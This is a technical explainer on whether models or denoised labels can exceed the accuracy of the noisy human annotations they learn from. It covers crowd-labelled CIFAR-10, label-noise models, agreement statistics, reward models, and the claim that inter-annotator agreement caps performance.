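# Can learned labellers or denoised labels outperform the noisy human labels they are trained on?

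## Human labels, their errors and what counts as beating them

Most machine learning systems depend at some point on labels that people assign, such as the name of the object in a photograph, whether a comment is toxic, or which of two chatbot answers to choose. The people who assign them, called annotators, range from crowdworkers to medical specialists, and all of them make mistakes. A learned labeller is a model trained on human labels, or guided by them, that then labels data itself. In some experiments, such models were more accurate than the annotators they learned from. Denoised labels, which researchers produce by combining, filtering or correcting the original human labels, can also be more accurate than the originals. The size of the gain depends on what kind of mistakes the annotators make, and whether it counts as beating them depends on how the comparison is made.

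### One case: three annotators and a network

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. Three different people labelled each image. The 747 workers got three cents for every ten images, with a limit of two minutes. The researchers wanted ordinary crowd labels, errors included, so they threw out only answers with an obvious fixed pattern.

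CIFAR-10's original labels came from a much more careful process. Its makers searched the web for each class name, and students paid by the hour then removed the images that did not belong. Wei and colleagues used these labels as gold labels, which are treated as correct for evaluation. Against them, a single crowd label was wrong 17 to 18% of the time, and a majority vote of each image's three crowd labels was wrong 9%.

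They then trained an image network on the crowd labels, using ordinary training and a range of methods designed for noisy labels, and tested it on 10,000 other CIFAR-10 images. One of these methods, Divide-Mix, first picks out the training images whose labels look correct, then learns from the rest in a different way.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels (training images) | Ordinary network (test images) | Divide-Mix (test images) |
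|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator per image | 82–83% | 85–86% | 95% |
| Majority of three annotators | 91% | 88% | 95% |
| Original gold labels | 100% by definition | 93% | 95% |

The ordinary network trained on single labels does slightly better than a single annotator, but clearly worse than three annotators voting. When trained on majority labels, it scores 88%, which is below the accuracy of those labels. Only the method built for noise beats both the single annotator and the vote. So the same network, in the same experiment, can be better than one annotator's labels and still worse than the majority's. Majority labels from three annotators cost three times as much to collect, which is a reason to care about both comparisons.

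The table compares human error rates on the training images with network error rates on the test images, which weakens the comparison. An earlier dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 human labels for each test image. Its participants had no time limit, and its makers dropped anyone who scored below 75% on easy images. Wei and colleagues put the error rate of those labels at about 5%. The ordinary network makes far more errors than these more careful annotators, and Divide-Mix makes about as many.

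### How labels are collected and why they go wrong

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had run or worked on annotation projects. The usual process has four stages. A team chooses the data and writes guidelines, recruits and trains annotators, checks the quality of their labels, and decides which labels to keep. Small decisions at any stage can change the result. One interviewee's team was marking trial transcripts for gender stereotypes and switched from labelling sentences to longer exchanges to raise agreement between annotators. The drawback was that a remark repeated three times in one exchange now counted only once.

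Some wrong labels come from inattention, as when annotators get tired or judge a text by its keywords without really reading it. Psychologists call these errors slips, and *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) distinguishes them from mistakes, which annotators make because they lack the knowledge the task needs. Other wrong labels come from guidelines that don't specify how to label a case, or from items that lack the necessary information, such as a blurred photograph, which no guideline can fix. Annotators can also apply different standards, as when one person finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another does not. Harvey and colleagues add that a label can be wrong because the wrong kind of annotator gave it. If a project wants to know what people prefer, an AI-generated preference is an error regardless of its content.

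Retraining annotators can reduce errors caused by inattention, but not those caused by a vague guideline. Harvey and colleagues cite managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting many annotators' work and refusing to pay them, even though the task was the more likely cause.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much items, annotators and labelling rounds each contribute to label error. Four annotators judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Two months later they reviewed the pooled labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. The paper models the log-odds of an error as a sum of contributions from the item, the annotator and the round. When an error was defined as a departure from the consensus, items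 varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.74, against 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for rounds. When it was defined as a label that its own annotator later rejected, annotators varied far more than items (1.19 against 0.05). Four people are too few to estimate precisely how much annotators vary in general, but the reversal shows that whether errors are attributed to hard items or unreliable people depends partly on whether one assumes a single correct answer for everybody.

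### Three kinds of label noise

Label noise is the difference between the labels collected and the correct ones. Researchers classify it by what the chance of a wrong label depends on, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) sets out the usual scheme. Here, x is the item, y is its true class and ỹ is the label an annotator gives.

- **Noise independent of the item.** Every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, and with K classes each wrong class is equally likely, at ε/(K − 1). An annotator who now and then clicks at random produces roughly this.
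- **Class-dependent noise.** The probability P(ỹ = j | y = i) varies with the true class i and the wrong class j, but is the same for all items in a class. The CIFAR-10 crowdworkers confused trucks with automobiles far more often than they confused most other classes.
- **Content-dependent noise**, which the literature calls instance-dependent. The probability P(ỹ = j | y = i, x) also varies with the particular item. A blurry X-ray attracts more wrong diagnoses than a sharp one, to take the example in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026).

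An error is random if it depends on nothing about the item except its true class and annotators make it independently of one another. A systematic error recurs on the same kind of item, and annotators often share it.

Human labelling errors depend on what is in the image. Wei and colleagues grouped the images of each class into five clusters by visual similarity and found that the pattern of wrong labels differed between clusters by far more than chance would produce. Most methods for handling noise, however, were developed on artificial errors. When Wei and colleagues flipped labels artificially, matching how often the crowd had confused each pair of classes but ignoring the content of each image, the ordinary network scored about 91%. It scored 85 to 86% on the real crowd labels, which had the same amount of noise. Results from artificially flipped labels are therefore likely to overstate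 how well a method handles human errors. The published rates also imply that all three annotators chose the same wrong class on about 0.5% of the images, so a vote among them could not correct those labels.

### Measuring agreement

Projects usually have no gold labels for most of their data (if they had, they would not need annotators), so they check whether annotators agree with one another. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Suppose Ana and Ben each mark the same 100 comments:

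| | Ben: toxic | Ben: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: toxic** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Ana: harmless** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 comments, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.80. Some of that is luck. Each calls 30% of the comments toxic, so if they labelled without reading they would still both say "toxic" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of comments and both say "harmless" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.58. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually fill:

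κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. The correction for chance matters most when one class is rare. If Ana and Ben had each marked only ten of the 100 comments as toxic, and never the same ones, they would still have agreed on 80. The number of agreements expected by chance would be 82, so kappa would be about −0.11.

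Krippendorff's alpha makes the same kind of chance correction and works with any number of annotators, items that some annotators skipped, and ordered labels such as star ratings. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.88 for the photographs in CIFAR-10H and 0.28 for MultiPref, a collection of human preferences between model responses.

High agreement shows that annotators are consistent, but they can still be wrong, for example if the whole team misreads a guideline in the same way. Low agreement alone does not determine how accurate a model trained on the labels can become.

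### Preferences and reward models

Unlike an image label, a preference label is a comparison. An annotator sees a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt, and says which is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives individual responses a numerical score, and then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

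To get from comparisons to scores, developers typically use the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, the probability that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. When two responses have close scores, the formula predicts that annotators will split. It includes no information about who the annotator was, so it treats a careless click the same as a considered minority opinion.

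### Three meanings of "outperform"

**One way to beat human labels is to be closer to the gold labels than a single annotator is.** The CIFAR-10 case uses this comparison, which is the most natural one where a correct answer exists, but it is only as reliable as the gold labels. In a related dataset with 100 classes, Wei and colleagues found pictures of a man holding a flatfish where the gold label was "flatfish" and the annotator's supposed error was "man". Some benchmarks have much worse gold labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult photographs, carry a wrong label. That estimate is rough, and for some of the images it rests on one volunteer's judgement, but an error rate anywhere near it would be larger than most differences between a model and a person.

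One way to test a model without gold labels is to check whether it agrees with held-out annotators more closely than they agree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model's label and the left-out person's label match those of the remaining annotators on each item. The model passes if it does better than at least half the annotators, after a statistical test and an allowance for the model being cheaper. Omar and colleagues adapted the idea to data where different people labelled different items. They take three human labels per item, swap one for the model's, and check that disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, does not grow by more than about a tenth. Of 201 pairings of a language model with a dataset, 71 passed with a standard prompt, and 95 passed when each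 model could use its best prompt.

Because of the allowances, a pass can mean "nearly as good". The swap raised agreement, which is the stricter reading of "outperform", in 49 of the 71 cases. The test also compares the model with one typical annotator from the pool, so a pass does not show that it beats the pool's majority vote. On CIFAR-10H, where gold labels exist, the test tracked accuracy well. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the annotators, because repeating a common human mistake raises agreement.

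One way for a labeller to beat human labels is to produce **more useful training data for another model**, judged by how good that model turns out to be. A labeller can agree perfectly with gold labels and still do badly on this test. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an existing high-quality reward model as the gold standard, in place of human judgement. A second reward model was made from it by squeezing the scores close together while keeping every pair of responses in the same order, so its accuracy was 100%. Other reward models, trained in the normal way, ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs correctly when the pairs came from the language model in training. Yet the language model improved more slowly under the perfectly accurate reward model than under less accurate ones.

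Training makes a language model's response more likely to the extent that it scores above the model's other likely responses, so if they all get almost the same score, training hardly changes their probabilities. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles the minimum time.

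Accuracy still matters. With longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped providing useful guidance sooner, and response quality, measured by the gold scores, could start to fall. The handicap is also specific to this way of training. If a developer instead generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

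## Why a model can average away random labelling errors

A model can be right where its training labels are wrong because it gives similar items similar predictions. Its prediction for one photograph of a cat therefore depends on the labels of many other cat photographs. When errors are random, the wrong labels on those photographs are spread over the other classes, so "cat" is usually still the most common label and the model can learn to predict it.

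### Two classes

Suppose every item belongs to class 0 or class 1, and let p be the true probability that an item with certain features is in class 1. For a clear item p is close to 0 or 1, and for an ambiguous one it is close to ½. Annotators flip each label with probability ε, whatever the item. A label of 1 can then come about in two ways: the item is in class 1 and the label survives, or it is in class 0 and the label flips. The probability q of seeing the label 1 is therefore

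q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

and subtracting ½ from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε is below ½, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so q and p lie on the same side of ½. The best prediction is the more probable class, which is therefore the same for the noisy labels as for the true ones. With 30% of labels flipped, an item with p = 0.9 has q = 0.66. The margin over ½ shrinks from 0.40 to 0.16, but the best prediction is still class 1. At ε = ½, every item has q = ½ and the labels contain no information.

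A learner with enough data to estimate q accurately will therefore make the same decisions as one that knows p, even if it doesn't know ε. If all the items are clear, its error rate can approach zero even though the annotators are wrong 30% of the time. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) traces the result to Gábor Lugosi's 1992 paper "Learning with an unreliable teacher".

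Lugosi also worked out how much the error rate can rise when the two classes flip at different rates. Suppose annotators turn 30% of the 1s into 0s but only 10% of the 0s into 1s. Then q crosses ½ where p is ⅔, so the learner gets the wrong answer on items with p between ½ and ⅔, but clear items are unaffected. In this example, its error rate can rise to twice the lowest achievable rate.

### More than two classes

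With K classes, and errors spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong ones, the same reasoning gives the probability of seeing label k:

q_k = (1 − εK/(K − 1)) p_k + ε/(K − 1)

The factor in front of p_k is positive as long as ε is below (K − 1)/K, so the most probable class remains the most probable after the errors are added. The limit is 50% wrong labels for two classes and 90% for ten. It rises with the number of classes because each wrong class receives a smaller share of the errors.

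Human errors are rarely spread so evenly. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) proved exactly when uneven errors matter. If every item has one clear correct class, uneven errors are harmless as long as the correct label is still the most common one for each item. If some items are ambiguous, an even spread is the only pattern that is safe for every possible dataset. For example, a blurred animal might be a cat with probability 0.40, a dog with 0.35 and a fox with 0.25. If annotators call 30% of foxes dogs and make no other mistakes, the label "dog" has probability 0.425 and overtakes "cat", even though annotators label most foxes correctly.

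### A network trained on labels that were 80% wrong

Before studying retinal photographs graded by many doctors, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested in *Who Said What* how bad labels could get before a network failed. They used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and replaced labels at random with one of the nine wrong digits, once, before training began. If they had drawn new errors each time they showed the network an image, it could have averaged out the errors from repeated showings of that image alone, which is impossible with a fixed set of human labels.

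Guan and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers of 5 × 5 filters (16 and 25 output channels), each followed by a layer that halves the resolution, then a hidden layer of 32 units and an output for each digit. They trained it on 50,000 images in batches of 200, and used another 10,000 to tune the learning rate and the size of the initial weights. They measured errors against the true labels of 10,000 test images.

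| Training labels wrong | Test error of the network |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

In the last row, the simulated annotator is right 20% of the time and the network 92%. The label counts help explain the difference. Each digit has roughly 5,000 training images, of which about 1,000 keep the correct label and about 440 get each of the nine wrong labels. A network that treats all the sevens alike is therefore trained to answer "7" for them more than twice as often as any other digit.

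That lead disappears as the error rate nears 90%. The factor in the formula above is 0.44 at 50% errors, 0.11 at 80%, 0.06 at 85% and 0 at 90%, where a picture of a seven is equally likely to carry any of the ten labels. Beyond 90%, the correct label is the least common one, so a network that learned the labels perfectly would rate it least likely. Guan and colleagues saw test error rise sharply once the labels became extremely unreliable. In similar experiments by Priebe and colleagues, networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 got worse only slowly until the error rate was close to the limit.

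When the correct label is only slightly more common than each wrong one, a model needs much more data to average away the errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled digits and added randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for each clean one, only about 11% of all labels were right, against 10% by chance, and a convolutional network still scored 91%. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels per clean one, and 10,000 when there were 50. Counting the random labels too, the training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000, or 23-fold. The lead of the correct label over each wrong one shrank from 9 percentage points to 2, a factor of 4.6, whose square is about 21. Sampling error normally behaves this way, since detecting a lead half as large takes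 about four times as much data.

Rolnick and colleagues also studied how this averaging happens during training. A network learns in small steps, each computed from a batch of examples. Within a batch, the adjustments from random labels roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Label noise therefore has an effect similar to reducing the batch size, and larger batches or smaller steps partly compensate for it.

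### How many noisy labels equal a clean one

Guan and colleagues estimated the worth of a noisy label from its mutual information with the truth, which is the amount by which seeing the label reduces uncertainty about the true class. They measured it in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Before seeing any label, all ten digits are equally likely, and the uncertainty is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. A clean label removes all of it. After a label that is right 20% of the time, the digit it names has probability 0.2 and each of the others 0.8/9 ≈ 0.089, so the remaining uncertainty is

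−0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.089 ≈ 2.26 nats

The label removes only 0.044 nats of uncertainty, compared with the 2.3 that a clean label removes, so 60,000 such labels are worth 60,000 × 0.044/2.3 ≈ 1,148 clean ones. This is close to the roughly 1,000 clean labels that Guan and colleagues needed to get a similar result. Counting only the 50,000 images used for training in the main experiment gives about 960, which is slightly closer.

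The number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label depends heavily on the number of classes. When 40% of labels are wrong, the formula gives about three for ten classes and 34 for two.

A more recent measurement suggests that models can learn less from noisy labels than the formula predicts. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained Laya, a pretrained model that reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. A language model had written the 2,818 training examples and their labels. With 20% of the labels replaced at random, the set was about as useful as a clean set 39% of its size. The mutual-information formula predicts 42% for questions with three options and 61% for questions with twelve. When the same number of labels were instead changed to the option most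 easily confused with the correct one, the measured figure was only 16%. These measurements are rough because each comes from a single training run and a fitted curve, but the gap between scattered and concentrated errors is large.

### Early learning and later memorisation

A network that memorises its labels, errors included, cannot average those errors away, and large networks are able to memorise them. *ChronoSelect* (2025) recounts early experiments in which standard networks fitted an entire training set with random labels. Arpit and colleagues later found that such networks fit simple, general patterns first and individual wrong labels only afterwards. The MNIST network of Guan and colleagues had little room to memorise because it had at most about 50,000 adjustable weights, or one per training image, whereas commonly used image networks have millions.

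Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, tracked a large network as it trained on CIFAR-10 with many labels randomised. At first the network predicted the true class for many mislabelled images. Later in training, it predicted the wrong labels instead.

In standard training, each example pulls the model's prediction towards its label with a strength proportional to the difference between the label and the predicted probability. Suppose there are two classes and 20% of labels are wrong. At the start the model gives each class 50%, so every example pulls equally hard, and the correct labels, which outnumber the wrong ones four to one, move the model towards the true pattern. Once the model gives the true class 80%, each correctly labelled example pulls with a strength of 0.2 and each wrongly labelled one with 0.8, so the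 two groups balance. A small model stops there, having learned the noisy probability q. A large model can go on to fit each wrong label separately, using details peculiar to that image, and the wrongly labelled examples now pull hardest. Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs even in a linear classifier, if the data have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples and the items of each class cluster tightly enough.

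One remedy is early stopping, which means ending training when accuracy on held-out items peaks. The held-out labels can be noisy too, provided their errors are random and evenly spread. A model with true accuracy A matches a noisy label with probability A(1 − ε) + (1 − A)ε/(K − 1), which rises with A as long as ε is below the same limit as before. With ten classes and 40% errors, models that are 80% and 90% accurate score only 49% and 54% against the noisy labels, but these scores still rank them correctly.

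Liu and colleagues let training continue and changed what the model is trained towards. For each image they keep a running average t of the model's own past predictions. To the usual loss they add the average over all images of

λ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩)

where p here is the vector of current predicted probabilities, ⟨p, t⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in p and t, and λ sets the strength. The term falls steeply as p and t come to agree on one class, so it holds the model to what it predicted early on, before memorisation. It keeps the pull of correctly labelled images alive and offsets that of the wrongly labelled ones.

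In their "40% noise" setting, they redrew 40% of CIFAR-10's labels at random from all ten classes, which left about 64% of labels correct because some redrawn labels were right by chance. Ordinary training reached 81.9% accuracy on test images, and the added term raised that to 89.2%. In the 80% setting, with about 28% of labels correct, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 73.9%. Even the ordinary network was more accurate than its labels in both settings, so memorisation removed only part of the gain from averaging.

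### Models that were pretrained before seeing the labels

A model that has already learned useful features from other data needs the noisy labels only to connect those features to class names. Zhu and colleagues took DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels, left its features unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top. On the crowd labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, the classifier reached about 98.7% accuracy when trained on one annotator's label per image. It still reached 95.7% when trained on a deliberately bad version of the labels, which takes a wrong answer wherever any of the three annotators gave one, so that 40% are wrong. Both scores are well above the 91% accuracy of a three-person majority vote, and the training used no special method for handling noise. However, much of this accuracy comes from DINOv2's pretraining on many images that the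 annotators never saw.

Pretraining can help even without a large or separate dataset. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczeinca, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) pretrained networks on the training images without labels, then trained them as usual on the same images with the noisy labels. This gave higher accuracy than training from scratch at every noise level, and the advantage grew with the noise.

Results are less reassuring when training also changes a pretrained language model's internal weights. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained three older models on 10,000 reviews labelled positive or negative, with some labels flipped. The table compares these models with Laya, whose tasks mostly have three or more options.

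| Model | No labels wrong | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 85.1% |
| Laya (0.4 billion) | 86.9% | 83.5% | 78.1% |

At 20% errors, every model is more accurate than its labels. At 40%, Qwen2 falls below the 60% accuracy of the labels, and Llama-2 becomes unpredictable. Three more Llama-2 runs that differed only in their random starting conditions scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Part of the damage comes from the choice of labels to flip. GPT-2 scored 75.5% when the labels with the most influence on training were flipped, and 82.3% when the same number were flipped at random. Laya already scored 69.4% before it saw any of the labels, so its accuracy can't be credited entirely to training on them.

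Random errors can still hurt pretrained models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gave Llama models many labelled examples in the prompt and found that labels with random errors always led to worse answers than equally accurate model-generated labels.

Reinforcement learning on problems with a checkable answer tolerates more labelling errors. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) replaced some of the answers to about 1,200 problems with random wrong numbers, and training still worked well when 60% of the answers were wrong. When 90% were wrong, the model did worse than one trained on a single problem with the correct answer. This tolerance is probably because the model earns a reward only when its answer matches the answer key, and it rarely produces an arbitrary wrong number. Most of the corrupted problems therefore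 teach it nothing, whereas a wrong class label trains a classifier to predict the wrong class.

### When the result holds

Averaging away random errors requires enough data. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with two classes and labels flipped at random at rate ε, the extra error from learning on n examples is at most on the order of √(V/n)/(1 − 2ε), where V measures how flexible the model is. Keeping the same guarantee as with clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many examples, which is about 3 times as many at 20% errors, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

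The model must be flexible enough to express the right decision rule, but not so flexible that it memorises the errors. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, noise hardly affected a linear classifier working directly on pixels, but the classifier was inaccurate even with clean labels. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proved that, for a model class of limited flexibility and a suitable loss, the error rate after training on evenly spread noise converges to the noise-free error rate as the amount of data grows. Priebe and colleagues extended this guarantee to some very large networks, under conditions on how they are trained. Both results apply in the limit of unlimited data, and in practice large networks trained from scratch on noisy labels do overfit.

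Averaging works only where the correct label is the most common one for that kind of item, so it cannot remove a mistake that most annotators make. Zhu and colleagues studied a deliberately bad set of CIFAR-10 labels, 40% of them wrong. They estimate from their own classifiers' predictions that a wrong class is the most likely label for at most about 4% of the images. If that is right, averaging could correct most of the errors in that dataset, but on those few images, more labels of the same kind would only make the model more certain of the wrong answer.

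## Whether agreement between annotators sets a ceiling

Inter-annotator agreement is not a strict ceiling on model performance. If two people agree on 80% of items, a model that has averaged away random errors can agree with each of them on more than 80%. Many researchers have nevertheless treated agreement as a ceiling, and when a model reaches it, they conclude that the task is solved or that nothing more can be learned from the dataset.

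### The claim and the evidence for it

Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) made an early, narrower version of this claim in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*. They evaluated programs that work out which meaning of a word a text uses, such as "crane" the bird or the machine. They assumed that disagreement between human judges limits how well researchers can measure a program, which leaves open how good the program is. They also noted that agreement depends heavily on the instructions. An earlier study found 68% agreement, and they found 96.8% under different conditions.

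Later papers turned this into a limit on the programs themselves. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected six statements of the claim, including one that average agreement is an upper bound on any classifier's accuracy. None of the six papers cited a source for it, and a professional literature search service couldn't find one either.

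Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) tested the idea on 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*. Their 83 annotators marked each tweet as negative, neutral or positive, and labelled about 15% of the tweets twice. The researchers then trained classifiers on sets that grew by 10,000 tweets at a time. They measured both the annotators and the classifiers with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that penalises confusing negative with positive more than confusing either with neutral.

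| Tweets | Alpha between annotators | Best alpha of the classifier | Training tweets at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.613 | 0.516 | about 90,000, still improving |
| Polish | 0.571 | 0.536 | 150,000 |
| Slovenian | 0.485 | 0.459 | 70,000 |
| Bulgarian | 0.367 | 0.378 | 40,000 |

The Polish and Slovenian classifiers levelled off just below their annotators' agreement, as expected if agreement sets a ceiling. But the classifiers for Bulgarian tweets, German tweets and tweets about Dow Jones companies exceeded their annotators' agreement. The Bulgarian margin could be chance, since only 1,819 tweets had labels from two people. Mozetič and colleagues argued that an alpha below 0.4 points to a problem in the annotation and shouldn't be treated as a ceiling. That would exclude the Bulgarian and German cases, but not the Dow Jones case, where alpha was 0.438. Excluding datasets with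 low agreement also removes the cases where a model has the most room to beat the annotators.

### Why the strict claim is false

Suppose two annotators are each right on 90% of items in a two-class task and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. With only two classes, two wrong labels match, so the annotators agree on 82%. A perfect model agrees with each annotator whenever that annotator is right, which is 90% of the time.

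The model doesn't have to be perfect. If a is the accuracy of each annotator and m the accuracy of the model, and all errors are independent, then

agreement between annotators: A = a² + (1 − a)²

agreement between model and annotator: ma + (1 − m)(1 − a)

and the second minus the first is (m − a)(2a − 1). For annotators who do better than chance, this is positive exactly when m is larger than a. Under these assumptions, then, any model that is more accurate than the annotators will break the supposed ceiling.

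The first equation can also be solved for a, which gives the annotators' accuracy from their agreement alone:

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 82% implies an accuracy of 90%, 70% implies about 82%, and 60% implies about 72%. The formula assumes two classes and two equally accurate annotators, each better than chance, whose errors are independent and equally likely on every item. The better-than-chance condition is needed because two annotators who are each wrong 90% of the time also agree on 82% of items. Agreement can't show how much annotators differ in skill, since a perfect annotator and one who is right 82% of the time would also agree on 82% of items. The formula fails most seriously when annotators share errors. If two annotators make the same mistakes on the same 10% of items, they agree on everything, and the formula gives an accuracy of 100% instead of 90%.

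Agreement between annotators doesn't set a ceiling even when it is corrected for chance. If the two classes are equally common, the annotators in the example have a kappa of 0.64 with each other, while the perfect model has a kappa of 0.80, the square root of 0.64, with each of them. Alpha behaves similarly. If the errors on the Polish tweets were random, a perfect classifier could have reached an alpha of roughly √0.571 ≈ 0.76. The plateau at 0.54 may therefore reflect the limits of the classifiers, which were all older types that performed about equally well.

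### Counterexamples and simulations

Boguslav and Cohen looked for published systems that scored above annotator agreement. Among about 100 candidate papers, they found six that reported such results, covering 20 systems. Most of the papers measured performance with F1, which combines the share of a class's items that a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct. Median annotator agreement was 0.75, and the systems' median score was 0.84.

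These comparisons are easier for a system to win when an adjudicator has corrected the test labels, because those labels contain fewer errors than one annotator's and the system can match them more often. A competition on extracting timelines from clinical notes offers a tougher comparison, in which a few systems matched the adjudicator's labels better than the annotators did.

Twenty systems are enough to refute the claim that agreement is always a ceiling, but they don't show how often systems exceed it, because the search kept only those that did. Boguslav and Cohen also argued that the results were not flukes, since systems scored higher where annotators agreed more (a rank correlation of 0.81). This argument is weak because high agreement forces high scores if every selected score has to lie between the agreement figure and 1, so even random results would show some correlation.

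Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to find out when a model agrees with annotators more than they agree with each other. In the first, each item is a single number x drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. Two simulated annotators each label it 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and 0 otherwise. Each annotator labels half of 1,000 training items, and both label the same 100 test items. The researchers train a logistic regression on the training labels and compare its answers with each annotator's test labels.

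Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. The model's kappa was about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the annotators. These items have no correct answer apart from the annotators' tendencies, so the model is "better" only in that it agrees with the annotators more than they agree with each other. It agrees more because its answers are consistent. When an item has a 70% chance of the label 1, two annotators agree on it with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, but a model that always answers 1 agrees with each of them 70% of the time.

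A second set of simulations varied four conditions:

- how consistently annotators applied their own standard
- how far apart the two annotators' thresholds for the label 1 were
- how much they relied on a second variable that the model never saw
- whether the model always gave its most probable answer or chose at random according to its probabilities

The model did better in 46 of the 54 combinations. Richie and colleagues considered one of these 46 realistic. In it, the annotators had a kappa of 0.61, used slightly different thresholds and relied mildly on the hidden variable.

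In all eight combinations where the model lost, the annotators used information that it lacked. In seven of them, the model also answered at random. In the eighth, the model always gave its best answer, but the annotators were highly consistent, had identical thresholds and relied heavily on the hidden variable. Older text classifiers also often lacked information that annotators used, because they saw little more than which words a text contained, while annotators understood the sentence. This may be why agreement between annotators seemed to set a ceiling for so long.

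The model's lead grew when the annotators' thresholds were further apart. It learned a threshold between the two, which was closer to each annotator's than theirs were to each other. Higher agreement with the annotators doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. If one annotator has the right threshold and the other is too lenient, the model's compromise is less accurate than the first annotator's labels.

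### What survives of the claim

**Agreement between annotators predicts a model's performance but doesn't limit it.** In the first simulation, agreement correlated with the model's score at 0.48. The rank correlation was 0.51 across all the published systems that Boguslav and Cohen analysed, including those that scored below annotator agreement. Part of the correlation arises because the same noisy labels are used to calculate both the agreement and the model's score. When the annotators happen to choose the more probable label on most test items, they agree more with each other and with the model.

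**Errors in the test labels cap the measured score**, which is close to what Gale and colleagues meant. If one annotator with 90% accuracy supplies the test labels, a perfect model scores 90%. If the labels are a majority vote of three such annotators who err independently, the vote is right 97.2% of the time, so a perfect model scores 97.2%. A model can exceed the cap only by reproducing the annotators' errors, which is possible when those errors are systematic.

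Researchers sometimes set this cap too low. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates an upper bound for models from how well a single annotator's answers match the combined answers of all annotators. With three annotators who are each 90% accurate, a single annotator matches the majority vote, which includes their own label, on 91% of items, while a perfect model matches it on 97.2%. The paper warns that models may exceed its bounds because the bounds are estimates, but in this example a good model would exceed the bound even if the estimate were exact.

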